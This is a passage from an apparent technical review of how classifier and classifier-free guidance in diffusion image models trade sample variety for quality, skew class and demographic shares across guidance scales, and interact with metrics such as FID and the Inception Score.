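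Reznik and colleagues also compared how strongly each classifier favoured a label with participants' reported confidence. On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, these measures had a weak positive correlation for the two convolutional networks. Robust classifiers still match people better than ordinary ones in this kind of test. In Tal Golan and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people tended to side with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

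*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison between natural images and a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, meaning all the inputs the network confidently assigns to that class. This set is close to what "the classifier's concept" means here. The paper measured the angles between the main directions in which natural images vary and those in which the set varies. The directions lined up about as well as random ones would for ordinary networks, and only slightly better for the most robust networks.

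A robust classifier still accepts a huge range of inputs that look nothing like photographs. This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' result, because a search that starts at a photograph and stays nearby covers only a small part of that range. A good generator restricts the search in a similar way, so a robust classifier probably needs one as much as an ordinary classifier does.

### Changing what the sampler asks for

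Dinh and colleagues left the classifier alone and changed the target it receives during sampling. They blamed ordinary guidance for suppressing features that a leopard shares with tigers and panthers. Their method, progressive guidance, replaces the gradient for the wanted class with a weighted sum over all the classes,

$$\sum_i a_i\,\nabla_x\log p(y_i\mid x),$$

where the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. For fixed weights, the quantity whose gradient this is reaches its maximum when the classifier's probabilities equal the weights. A weight of 0.36 on "leopard" therefore asks for a picture that the classifier considers 36% likely to be a leopard, and guidance stops pushing for more.

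The weights change during sampling. In the leopard example, "leopard" starts with a weight of 0.0022, "tiger" with 0.0016 and "panther" with 0.0014, and the other ImageNet classes share the rest. The weight for "leopard" rises to 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end, so the early drafts can develop features common to many animals before guidance narrows to leopards. Dinh and colleagues set the starting weights by having ChatGPT describe each class and using CLIP to measure how similar the descriptions were.

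Both the schedule and the choice of related classes seem to matter. For a generator trained without labels on 64×64 pictures, progressive guidance lowered FID from 6.40 to 5.16 and raised precision from 0.65 to 0.72 and recall from 0.54 to 0.56. When the weights stayed at their starting values, FID rose to 73. Starting from equal weights for all classes gave an FID of 16.4, worse than ordinary guidance.

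Held-out classifiers, which are trained separately, provide more relevant evidence. When Dinh and colleagues adjusted the scales so that both methods had about the same FID, these classifiers gave the intended label to 79.7% of the samples from ordinary guidance and 85.0% of those from progressive guidance. This suggests that progressive guidance relies less on quirks of one particular classifier. But all of the held-out classifiers might share a shortcut, and the comparison includes no human judgments. Progressive guidance at least needs no new training, and in a test with another improvement to guidance already in place, generating 50,000 pictures took 341 GPU-hours with or without it.

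Another option is to apply guidance at fewer sampling steps. *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2024) compares guidance to overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training data. Guided samples fit the peculiarities of the guiding classifier, so that classifier's loss falls without a matching improvement on a classifier not used for guidance. Applying guidance at a fifth of the steps or fewer reduced this problem, improved the quality scores and cut the running time by about 40%.

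## How does guidance bias the range of outputs?

If the classifier is more confident about some members of a class than others, the guided samples as a group can misrepresent the class, even when each one is recognisable.

Suppose half of a generator's unguided corgis face the camera and half have their backs to it. People recognise both, but the classifier gives the front views a probability of 0.9 and the rear views 0.6. Guidance at scale $s$ aims to weight each image by $p(y\mid x)^s$, which multiplies the ratio of front to rear views by $(0.9/0.6)^s=1.5^s$:

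| Guidance scale $s$ | Front views | Rear views | Average classifier probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.89 |

As the guidance scale increases, the classifier's average probability rises, but the rear views almost disappear. Real samplers can narrow the range further than this formula predicts, as Bradley and Nakkiran's example showed.

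The skew depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the classifier gave front views 0.99 and rear views 0.98, front views would make up only about 53% of the samples at scale 10.

Guidance can also skew the samples when the classifier's average confidence is the same for both subtypes. For example, it might give every front view a probability of 0.6, half of the rear views 0.9, and the other half 0.3. At scale 1, the split between front and rear views stays at 50/50. At scale 10, the rear views at 0.9 outweigh everything else, and rear views make up about 97% of the samples.

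Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, prove that neither kind of skew occurs if the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in every group, not just the same average, at every noise level. This is because a group's weight at scale $s$ is its unguided share times the average of $p(y\mid x)^s$ over its members, and identical distributions give identical averages for every $s$. This proof covers the target distribution. For the samples that guidance actually produces, they prove a similar result only in a Gaussian setting.

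### Training a generator against a classifier

The clearest theory of this narrowing comes from an older design. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, against a discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the generator a class label as well, and added a classifier that tries to recover the label from the image. Their design, AC-GAN, has two training terms:

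$$L_S=E[\log P(\text{real}\mid x_{\text{real}})]+E[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_{\text{fake}})]$$

$$L_C=E[\log P(c\mid x_{\text{real}})]+E[\log P(c\mid x_{\text{fake}})]$$

The discriminator and classifier are two outputs of one network, which learns to maximise $L_S+L_C$. The generator learns to maximise $L_C-L_S$, so its images should be hard to tell from real ones and easy to classify. Later versions multiply the classification term by a weight $\lambda$.

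This classifier acts during training rather than sampling, but the weight $\lambda$ has much the same effect as a guidance scale. If the realism term were the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator's distribution for a class to an unguided prior, the best generator would sample from $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^\lambda$, which is the target distribution of guidance at scale $\lambda$. The GAN's realism term is different, so the correspondence is only approximate.

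Only the second half of $L_C$ depends on the generator. Write $Q$ for the generator's distribution of images and labels and $C$ for the classifier's probabilities. The generator's classification loss then splits into two parts:

$$-E_Q[\log C(y\mid x)]=H_Q(Y\mid X)+E_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(y\mid x)\,\|\,C(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The divergence on the right is zero when the generator's labels match the classifier's probabilities. The conditional entropy $H_Q(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty remaining about the requested label once the image is known. It is zero only if each image could have come from just one class, so minimising it pushes the generator away from images that two classes share.

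Shu, Bui and Ermon's 2017 workshop poster, *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, demonstrated this bias with handwritten digits. One class contained 0s and 1s, and the other contained 0s and 2s. A zero was equally likely to belong to either class, so even a perfect classifier could only give it a probability of 0.5 for each class. Half of the real images were zeros, but the generator produced fewer of them as the weight on the classifier increased. Above a weight of about 2, it almost never produced one.

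The same thing happened with ordinary digit classes, where the generator drew 1s without serifs. A 1 with serifs is easy for people to read, but it looks a little like a 2, so it lies closer to the boundary between those classes. The generated digits got a higher Inception Score than the real ones, 9.94 against 9.80.

*Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu et al., 2019) proves that the classification term can bias the images produced for each class even when the generated images as a whole perfectly match the real ones. For example, if the classifier considers a photograph 60% likely to be a Pembroke corgi and 40% likely to be a Cardigan, a faithful generator would produce it for both labels in that proportion, with an average loss of $-0.6\log 0.6-0.4\log 0.4\approx 0.67$. Producing it only for "Pembroke" gives a loss of $-\log 0.6\approx 0.51$. The loss is therefore lowest when each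 image appears under a single label, which removes all the Pembroke-like dogs from the Cardigan class.

Bias can also arise when classes don't overlap. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (Dinh, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two separate classes in which an AC-GAN still learns the wrong distribution. The generator in the example has a single adjustable parameter, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Chidambaram and colleagues found a similar effect with guidance, where large scales pushed samples to the far end of a class that didn't overlap with any other.

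### Two ways to correct the training

Gong and colleagues cancel the entropy term with a second classifier, trained only on generated images. It predicts the label that the generator received, and the generator learns to make this prediction difficult. When the second classifier is optimal, its loss equals $H_Q(Y\mid X)$, so subtracting that loss from the generator's loss leaves only the divergence.

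On the mixed digit classes, the twin-classifier generator drew about the right share of zeros at every weight Gong and colleagues tried. It also lowered FID from AC-GAN's 82.45 to 7.22 on CIFAR-100, and from 184.41 to 23.75 on ImageNet. These FID comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because they use a classification weight of 1, and Gong and colleagues found that AC-GAN needs a much smaller weight to score well. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, gave AC-GAN a weight of 0.2 and got an FID of 11.24 on CIFAR-100, against 10.38 for the twin-classifier version.

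Hou and colleagues also found a remaining fault in the twin-classifier method. With an optimal classifier, AC-GAN's classification term equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y}\|P_{X,Y})-\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\|P_X)+H_Q(Y\mid X),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real images and labels. The second classifier removes the entropy but leaves the middle part. Its minus sign means that the generator can lower its loss by making its images, taken together, less like real ones. The discriminator has to counteract this, and Hou and colleagues blame the conflict for unstable training.

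Their own classifier has two versions of every label, such as "real corgi" and "generated corgi". The generator gets a reward when an image scores as a real corgi and a penalty when it scores as a generated one. Suppose front views are twice as common among the generated corgis as among the real ones. An optimal classifier then rates a generated front view half as likely to be a real corgi as a generated one, which pushes the generator to make fewer. An ordinary classifier would keep giving front views a probability of 0.9 however many the generator made.

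The results below come from one set of experiments on CIFAR-100, in which all three methods used the same form of realism loss. Intra-class FID measures FID within each class separately, so it detects a narrow range of outputs within a class better than ordinary FID does.

| | Precision | Recall | Intra-class FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 0.758 | 0.365 | 168.9 |
| Twin classifiers | 0.757 | 0.602 | 134.8 |
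| Real and generated labels | 0.739 | 0.702 | 103.8 |

Recall nearly doubled from the first method to the last, while precision fell by only 0.019. Most of AC-GAN's loss of variety therefore added very little precision.

### Three sources of skew

Classifier guidance can make the outputs for a class less varied or less balanced by dropping ambiguous members of the class, exaggerating a feature the classifier uses as a shortcut, or passing on an imbalance already in the generator's prior.

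Guidance removes ambiguous members of a class even when the classifier is perfect. If 40% of viewers would say that a picture of a corgi from behind shows a fox, a 0.6 probability of "corgi" accurately describes human opinion. At a scale of 10, guidance will still remove nearly all such pictures in favour of those that get 0.9.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut feature, such as a grass background, is less confident in images that lack it, even when people find them easy to recognize. Suppose 60% of unguided corgi samples show grass and the rest show carpet or pavement, and the classifier assigns "corgi" a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.8 elsewhere. At a guidance scale of 10, 89% of the samples will show grass. People easily recognize a corgi on a carpet, so the classifier is at fault and better training could help. Asking people to name the images that guidance makes rarer, without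 giving them a hint, would distinguish this case from real ambiguity.

Guidance preserves the generator's imbalance between subtypes if the classifier assigns both the same class probability. A generator that makes 80% front views will then make 80% at every guidance scale. If the classifier assigns 0.9 to front views and 0.6 to rear views, guidance at scale 4 raises the share of front views from 80% to 95%. Swapping those probabilities lowers the share to 44%. In practice, guidance seems more likely to amplify the imbalance, because the classifier often learns from the same photographs as the generator, so its training data contains more of the common subtype.

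Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such imbalances in four text-to-image models. They generated images from the captions of 10,000 real images and compared how strongly 32,000 automatically extracted visual features appeared in the two sets. Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were much weaker in the generated images, while palm trees and wood textures were much stronger. Features that were rare in the real images tended to match worst. Text-to-image models usually run with guidance, so some of these gaps may come from guidance rather than the prior.

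### Gender and race at different scales

Kim and colleagues separate these effects by measuring how each group's share of the outputs changes with the guidance scale. They define model bias as the gap between a group's share at a reference scale and a chosen target, such as 50% women. Guidance bias is any further change in that share at other scales.

Their most direct test uses ordinary classifier guidance with a generator trained on CelebA. They generated smiling people or blond people at eight guidance scales from 0 to 13, and another classifier labelled each face as male or female. Across these scales, the share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points for smiling faces and 39.2 points for blond ones. As the scale rose, whichever gender was already in the majority made up a larger share of the samples.

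To find out how much of this came from the classifier, they trained a new one with an extra penalty whenever its outputs differed in distribution between men and women. They kept the generator and sampling method the same. The range fell to 3.5 points for smiling faces and 12.4 points for blond faces, and image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly. The original classifier must therefore have caused most of the change.

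It is less clear why the original classifier gave men and women different scores. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so the classifier may have learned to use feminine features as a shortcut for identifying blond hair. Blond hair might also be easier to see when it is long. Both explanations predict the same drift in the share of women, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

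Kim and colleagues also tested text-to-image models, each at five scales of classifier-free guidance. They generated faces for 33 occupations and used CLIP to label each person's gender. In FLUX.2, a recent model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points across scales. At the most unbalanced scale for each occupation, the share was on average 44.3 points away from 50%, so the rarer gender made up about 6% of the images. This average distance was 43.0 points for Stable Diffusion 3 and 32.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they sorted people into four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3, the average range across scales was 20.2 points.

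These ranges slightly overstate the effect, since chance alone would make the highest and lowest shares differ. The labels are another weakness, because CLIP assigns one of two genders from appearance and may do so differently on the less distinct images that weak guidance produces. The comparison with an adjusted form of guidance, which lowered FLUX.2's range from 15.9 to 8.4 points under the same measurement, is more informative.

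Debiasing a model at one guidance scale doesn't guarantee that it stays debiased at others either. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at its default scale of 7.5. At other scales, the share of women still varied by 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other.

### When guidance doesn't increase the skew

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. For 25 of the occupations, Kim and colleagues took United States workforce statistics as a baseline and compared low and high guidance scales, using four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, guidance increased the majority's share for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but for only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

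Kim and colleagues trace the asymmetry to what the generator produces without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance amplifies whatever is more common with the prompt than without it. In FLUX.2, guidance had no net effect when about 63% of the people were women, which suggests that its unprompted images lean female. Suppose a prompt gives 60% women without guidance and an empty prompt gives 63%. Because the prompt makes women slightly rarer, guidance increases the share of men, even though most of the images show women. If only gender mattered, a guidance scale of 4 would reduce the share of women from 60% to about 51%. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the point of no effect moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank, as this explanation predicts.

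Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using CLIP to score how masculine the people in its images looked at guidance scales up to 20. The scores depended heavily on the prompt. Portraits of lawyers scored high at every scale and portraits of librarians scored low, while lead scientists in a laboratory stayed close to the middle. Using a faster model trained to predict these scores, the researchers estimated that the largest gap from an even balance at any scale was 0.37 to 0.47 for lawyers and 0.41 to 0.51 for librarians, but only 0.07 to 0.17 for scientists. A skew present at every scale probably comes mostly from the generator or the prompt, so turning guidance down would not remove it.

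There is less evidence about skin tone. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares models modified to generate images in fewer steps, and does not vary the guidance scale. For 32 occupations, one of these models, Turbo, shifted the distribution of perceived skin tones by 0.111 from its reference, where 0 means no change. Another, Lightning, shifted it by 0.016, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in perceived gender were also close to zero for two of the four models tested, and slightly negative for a third. A vision-language model assigned the labels, and the paper warns that the results don't establish that bias is amplified in general.

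Guidance can also correct an imbalance. *Debias Anything* (2026) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards an equal number of men and women. In one set of six firefighters generated from fixed starting noise, three changed gender while their clothing, pose and background stayed the same. On celebrity faces, guidance from a predictor trained on gender labels reduced image quality more than the paper's method did for the same remaining imbalance.

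### Variety as a price

People often accept less variety in return for clearer images. Kim and colleagues list default guidance scales of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. These are all well above 1, the value that would in theory reproduce the prior's own version of the class. Someone who wants one good picture of a corgi may not care that the next fifty would look much the same. But the loss of variety matters when someone wants a varied set of training images, or when thousands of people ask for a picture of a doctor and nearly all of them get a man.

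Even if losing some variety is an acceptable exchange, part of the loss may be unnecessary. The adjusted guidance that roughly halved FLUX.2's range barely changed its CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits the prompt (28.17 instead of 28.18). Odena and colleagues found that low variety and poor quality tended to occur together in their AC-GANs. Of the ImageNet classes whose samples were very similar to one another, 74% had samples that a separate classifier labelled correctly no more than 1% of the time. However, they compared different classes rather than changing the classifier's weight within a class, so this may only show that training had failed for some classes.

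Some of the trade-off between range and quality is real, though. Gong and colleagues' generator got a lower Inception Score on ImageNet than a competing GAN (28.9 against 38.1), and they suggest that it sometimes drew images from the region where two classes overlap. A generator must include ambiguous members of a class to reproduce it faithfully, but a user who asks for a corgi may not mind losing the ones that look like foxes.

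## Does guidance without a separate classifier avoid the problem?

FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion use classifier-free guidance, which is computed from the generator's own predictions rather than the gradient of a separately trained classifier. This removes one possible source of adversarial examples, but changing the guidance scale still changed the mix of people in their pictures. Guidance still pushes images towards whatever sets a class apart in the training data, which may not be what people mean by the class.

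### Two predictions from one network

Ho and Salimans train a single diffusion model on labelled images and hide the label at random. Hiding it from 10% or 20% of the examples worked about equally well, while hiding it from half worked worse. The network learns to estimate the noise in a draft $x_t$ both with the label, $\epsilon(x_t,y)$, and without it, $\epsilon(x_t)$. At every sampling step, the sampler computes both estimates and combines them:

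$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,y)-w\,\epsilon(x_t).$$

At $w=0$, this is ordinary sampling with a label. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the label makes. If the estimate for a pixel is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, $w=3$ gives $4\times 0.5-3\times 0.3=1.1$, well above both estimates. In many systems, the guidance scale is $1+w$, so Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 means $w=6.5$.

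The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A noise estimate is approximately $-\sigma_t$ times the score, where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, so the difference between the two estimates is

$$\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\approx-\sigma_t\nabla\log\frac{p(x_t\mid y)}{p(x_t)}=-\sigma_t\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The last step holds because the ratio $p(x_t\mid y)/p(x_t)$ equals $p(y\mid x_t)/p(y)$, and $p(y)$ is the same for every image. The ratio therefore acts as an implicit classifier.

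Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 has the label "corgi". Portraits of a certain kind make up 10% of the corgi photographs and 0.01% of all photographs. The ratio of these shares is 1,000, which gives a corgi probability of $0.001\times 1{,}000=1$. Blurred rear views also make up 10% of the corgi photographs, but 0.02% of all photographs, because half of all such views show foxes. Their ratio is therefore 500, and their corgi probability is 0.5. At $w=4$, guidance is meant to favour the portraits over the rear views by a factor of $(1{,}000/500)^4=16$, just as it would with a perfect separate classifier.

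If the predictions were exact, the difference between the estimates would be the gradient of the implicit classifier's log-probability. Ho and Salimans point out that with a real network, the difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. A gradient gives the slope at each point on a surface, so the rises and falls around any closed loop must cancel, but training doesn't enforce this.

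### What Ho and Salimans's experiment settles

FID and IS both depend on a classifier, so Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance improves these metrics only by fooling such classifiers. They also asked whether guided diffusion models were starting to resemble GANs, which were already known to score well on both metrics.

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" tested guidance without the classifier and found a similar trade-off, with the best FID at a small guidance weight $w$ and the best IS at the largest $w$ tested. As $w$ increased, individual pictures became clearer and the set became less varied. Guidance can therefore improve samples without following a classifier's gradient.

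However, this doesn't rule out an adversarial attack in classifier guidance. Guidance could raise IS by selecting the most distinctive members of a class, which almost any classifier labels confidently, or by adding faint patterns that only neural networks respond to. Results from classifier-free guidance suggest that selecting distinctive members can be enough to raise IS, but classifier guidance might still do both. To find out, researchers could match samples from the two methods on IS and ask people to name each sample's class without a hint. Ho and Salimans didn't run such a test.

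They also make the stronger claim that their sampler follows "step directions that do not resemble classifier gradients at all". Their argument shows only that these directions are not exactly a classifier's gradient. The learned difference could still be very close to one, and would be one if the predictions were perfect. They don't measure how close it is.

Classifier-free guidance can also raise the scores through a shortcut, without any adversarial attack. Ho and Salimans's generator and the Inception network used to score it were both trained on ImageNet. If ImageNet's horse photographs often carried a watermark, as in the earlier example, adding watermarks to generated horses could raise IS.

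### Whose concept the samples follow

An exact implicit classifier, like a perfect separate one, would reproduce the labeling or captioning in its training data. If one in ten pictures captioned "corgi" showed a corgi-shaped mug, a perfect generator at $w=0$ would produce such a mug in one in ten images for that caption.

Even an exact implicit classifier can favour a shortcut, such as grass in pictures of corgis, early in sampling, when only broad patches of colour are visible. Suppose 60% of corgi photographs and 10% of all photographs have a grassy background. Green drafts are then six times as common among corgis as among all images, and other drafts are only $0.4/0.9\approx 0.44$ times as common, so guidance pushes early drafts towards green. If the sampler fully reached the guided distribution at that stage, $w=1$ would raise the share of green drafts from 60% to about 95%. The push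 would fade once the corgi was clear, because a clear corgi gets a probability near 1 on grass or on carpet, but the background would already be grassy.

Guidance can also amplify the generator's own errors. If the two noise estimates had independent errors of equal size, the combined estimate at $w=3$ would have an error $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ times as large. The real figure is probably lower, because both estimates come from the same network. Any error they share would not grow, since most of it cancels in the subtraction. Ho and Salimans noticed that their samples at $w=3$ had saturated colours, which people wouldn't consider part of most ImageNet classes. The saturation could come from these errors or from the exaggeration of real differences between classes.

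A classifier derived from a generator might also be worse than one trained directly. Ho and Salimans cite a 2004 finding by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio that directly trained classifiers generally did better, even in artificial cases where the generative model had exactly the right form.

### Away from the boundary between classes

Classifier-free guidance also moves drafts much as classifier guidance does. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Xiaoming Zhao and Alexander Schwing tried both on the one-dimensional clusters described earlier. Without extra guidance, a generator trained with labels moved its drafts along nearly straight paths. Classifier guidance at a scale of 4 bent the paths only slightly, while classifier-free guidance at a scale of 2.5, or $w=1.5$, bent them sharply away from zero, where the two classes meet. Zhao and Schwing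 suspect that hiding labels during training makes classifier-free guidance more sensitive.

They question an assumption in Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation, which classifier-free guidance inherits. It states that adding noise to a draft works the same way whatever its label:

$$\hat q(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,y)=q(x_{t+1}\mid x_t).$$

At a guidance scale of 1, a generator trained with labels should produce the same drafts as one trained without labels and paired with a classifier, if both start from the same noise. Zhao and Schwing write that this often fails. They trained both kinds and found that the two generators' drafts differed across 20,000 samples.

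The discrepancy is real, but this assumption can't explain it in a standard diffusion model. The program adds noise without using the label, so corgis and teapots get the same kind of noise, and the equation holds by construction. Removing the noise does depend on the label, and the classifier's term in the derivation accounts for that. Errors in the trained networks or the limited number of sampling steps are more likely causes.

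Zhao and Schwing's main idea doesn't need the assumption to fail. They argue that generators learn poorly near the boundary between classes, where images with different labels mix, and that strong guidance gives clearer pictures by avoiding this region. To test the idea on images, they trained another network to move each finished sample towards one of its nearest neighbours among the real pictures. A sample already close to a real picture hardly moves. An earlier version of *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* gives the FID on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of scales:

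| Classifier-free guidance scale | FID before correction | FID after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 5.10 | 5.72 |
| 2.25 | 8.02 | 5.82 |
| 2.75 | 10.75 | 6.18 |
| 4.0 | 16.34 | 7.49 |

The correction helps most at the largest guidance scale and slightly hurts at the smallest. This only weakly supports the boundary account, because strong guidance should already have moved the samples away from the boundary. The correction may instead be undoing the exaggeration that guidance caused, which would fit the earlier version's claim that it restores variety at large scales. With no extra guidance, the same generator had an FID of 1.85, far better than any corrected result. Results on ImageNet were also unsatisfactory, where Zhao and Schwing had no reliable way to find the nearest real picture.

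### When the draft suits another class

Guidance can also spoil a picture by pushing the draft toward a class it doesn't suit. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucinations, which it defines as samples that could never have appeared in the training data, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. It follows earlier work by Aithal and colleagues, who traced hallucinations to blending between separate groups of training images. The true score would push a draft firmly out of the gap between two groups, but the learned score is too smooth there and pushes too gently.

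Guidance pushes the sample more strongly towards a fixed class. But if the starting noise is developing into a square and the fixed class is a triangle, the sampler has to make large corrections, and larger corrections introduce larger errors. Dynamic guidance therefore chooses the target class again at every step. A noise-aware classifier finds the most probable class for the current draft, and the sampler guides the draft towards it.

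In one test, every training image contained copies of a single shape, so any picture that mixed shapes was a hallucination. Dynamic guidance removed 74% of the hallucinations that occurred without guidance, while ordinary classifier guidance removed 11%. For photographs of hands, the figures were 45% and 18%. With dynamic guidance, however, the user no longer chooses the class. The classifier has more influence because it selects the target as well as the direction. Triaridis and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour classes that are easy to identify, and they found some classes over-represented.

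On ImageNet, dynamic guidance reached a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.52, compared with 0.69 and 0.55 for ordinary classifier guidance. Triaridis and colleagues then replaced the ImageNet classes with 5,000 groups of similar-looking images that a program had formed without using the labels. Precision and recall were about as good as with the real classes. Guidance toward groups that nobody has named can therefore improve these scores, so a gain in precision is poor evidence that the samples match the human concept.

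They also adapted the method to classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older text-to-image model. For a prompt such as "a horse in a field", a language model wrote more specific versions, with the horse galloping or lying down. During sampling, a second model compared the emerging picture with these versions and switched to the one that fitted best. The share of pictures that eighteen participants considered hallucinated fell from 52.7% to 45.3%, with a drop for every participant. The 52.7% is high, given that those pictures came from ordinary classifier-free guidance at its default scale. However, participants had different thresholds for what counted as a hallucination, and they were looking for faults rather than naming what they saw.

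### Do generators classify more like people?

If the classifier hidden in a generator judged images as people do, classifier-free guidance would be easier to trust. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used text-to-image models to label pictures. With the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a test picture and removed it once for each class name. The answer was the class whose reconstruction came closest to the original. (A third model, Parti, can calculate the probabilities directly.)

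Some test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. When people named either object, they chose the shape 96% of the time. Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier chose it only 21% of the time. Imagen's mistakes also matched people's more closely than any other compared model's did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the ResNet-50. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

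Training on noisy pictures can give a network most of the preference for shape without teaching it to generate images, because noise hides fine texture. In a control experiment, Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with diffusion-style noise, and its preference for shape rose from 21% to 78%. A noise-aware classifier may therefore have some of this preference too. But the ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures agreed less with people's mistakes (0.18) than the ordinary one did, so a network can prefer shape without judging pictures as people do.

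*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies that also question the generators' advantage. Wolff and colleagues (2026) partly reproduced the advantage by blurring the inputs to an ordinary classifier. Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that latent diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ImageNet classifiers did.

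These comparisons used models that differed in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept all three fixed and varied only the training goal. They used a classifier network, whose logits also contain an estimate of $p(x)$ that ordinary training does not constrain. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between learning $p(y\mid x)$, at $\alpha=0$, and learning $p(x)$, at $\alpha=1$. In all six comparisons with people, the best match came from a mixture, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.8. In the one on judging how glossy a surface looks, pure classification beat pure generation, although an earlier comparison of two different architectures had favoured the generative model.

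The purely generative network ($\alpha=1$) was bound to do badly on the tests that involve naming objects, because it never learns the labels. The decline from $\alpha=0.5$ to $\alpha=0$ is more informative, since it suggests that learning what images look like makes a classifier more humanlike. Text-to-image generators learn from captions as well as pictures, so they don't correspond to either end of this range.

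Generators may match people better on whether a picture looks natural than on what it shows. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reports that the losses of the best generative models followed people's judgements of naturalness more closely than did any of the image encoders or quality measures it tested. Naturalness depends mainly on $p(x)$, whereas classifier-free guidance amplifies the ratio $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$. A generator could therefore match people's judgements of naturalness and still exaggerate the features that separate corgis from everything else.

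## What do training losses and quality scores fail to show?

A guided generator can score well on every metric its developers routinely compute and still produce samples that people wouldn't recognise as the requested class. Some of these metrics use real photographs rather than guided samples, and the others depend on a classifier's features.

### What the training losses measure

The generator's loss, in the notation of Ho and Salimans, is

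$$E_{\epsilon,\lambda}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda)-\epsilon\|^2\big],\qquad z_\lambda=\alpha_\lambda x+\sigma_\lambda\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a real photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\lambda$ sets how much of the photograph remains visible, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The cross-entropy loss of a noise-aware classifier is also computed only on noisy real photographs.

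Neither loss formula contains the guidance scale, so raising the scale from 1 to 10 leaves both losses unchanged, even though it greatly improved the FID of Dhariwal and Nichol's unlabelled generator.

Guidance can also push drafts into regions that noisy photographs rarely reach. Suppose one training example in a million falls in such a region, and the generator's squared error there is 1,000 times its usual value. This raises the average loss by only 0.1%. But if guidance sends half of the drafts through that region, the errors could ruin half of the samples.

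Even without guidance, a training objective that is better in theory may not produce better pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol note that the simple squared error above works better in practice than the variational bound, which is derived directly from the probability the model assigns to the data.

The guiding classifier's confidence is measured on the guided samples, but guidance raises it directly, so it is circular to treat a high value as evidence that guidance worked. A low value is more informative because it means that guidance failed even by the classifier's standard.

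### The Inception Score

IS and FID both use Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that usually takes no part in guidance. For each generated image $x$, it gives the probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ of the 1,000 labels. Averaging these over all the generated images gives $p(y)$. The Inception Score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence inside the brackets measures how much one image's label probabilities differ from the average. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score is a difference between two entropies:

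$$\ln \mathrm{IS}=H(y)-H(y\mid x).$$

The first term is highest when all labels are equally common across the set. The second is the average uncertainty about a single image's label, and it is zero when Inception assigns each image a label with probability 1. The score therefore lies between 1 and 1,000. The formula doesn't use real photographs.

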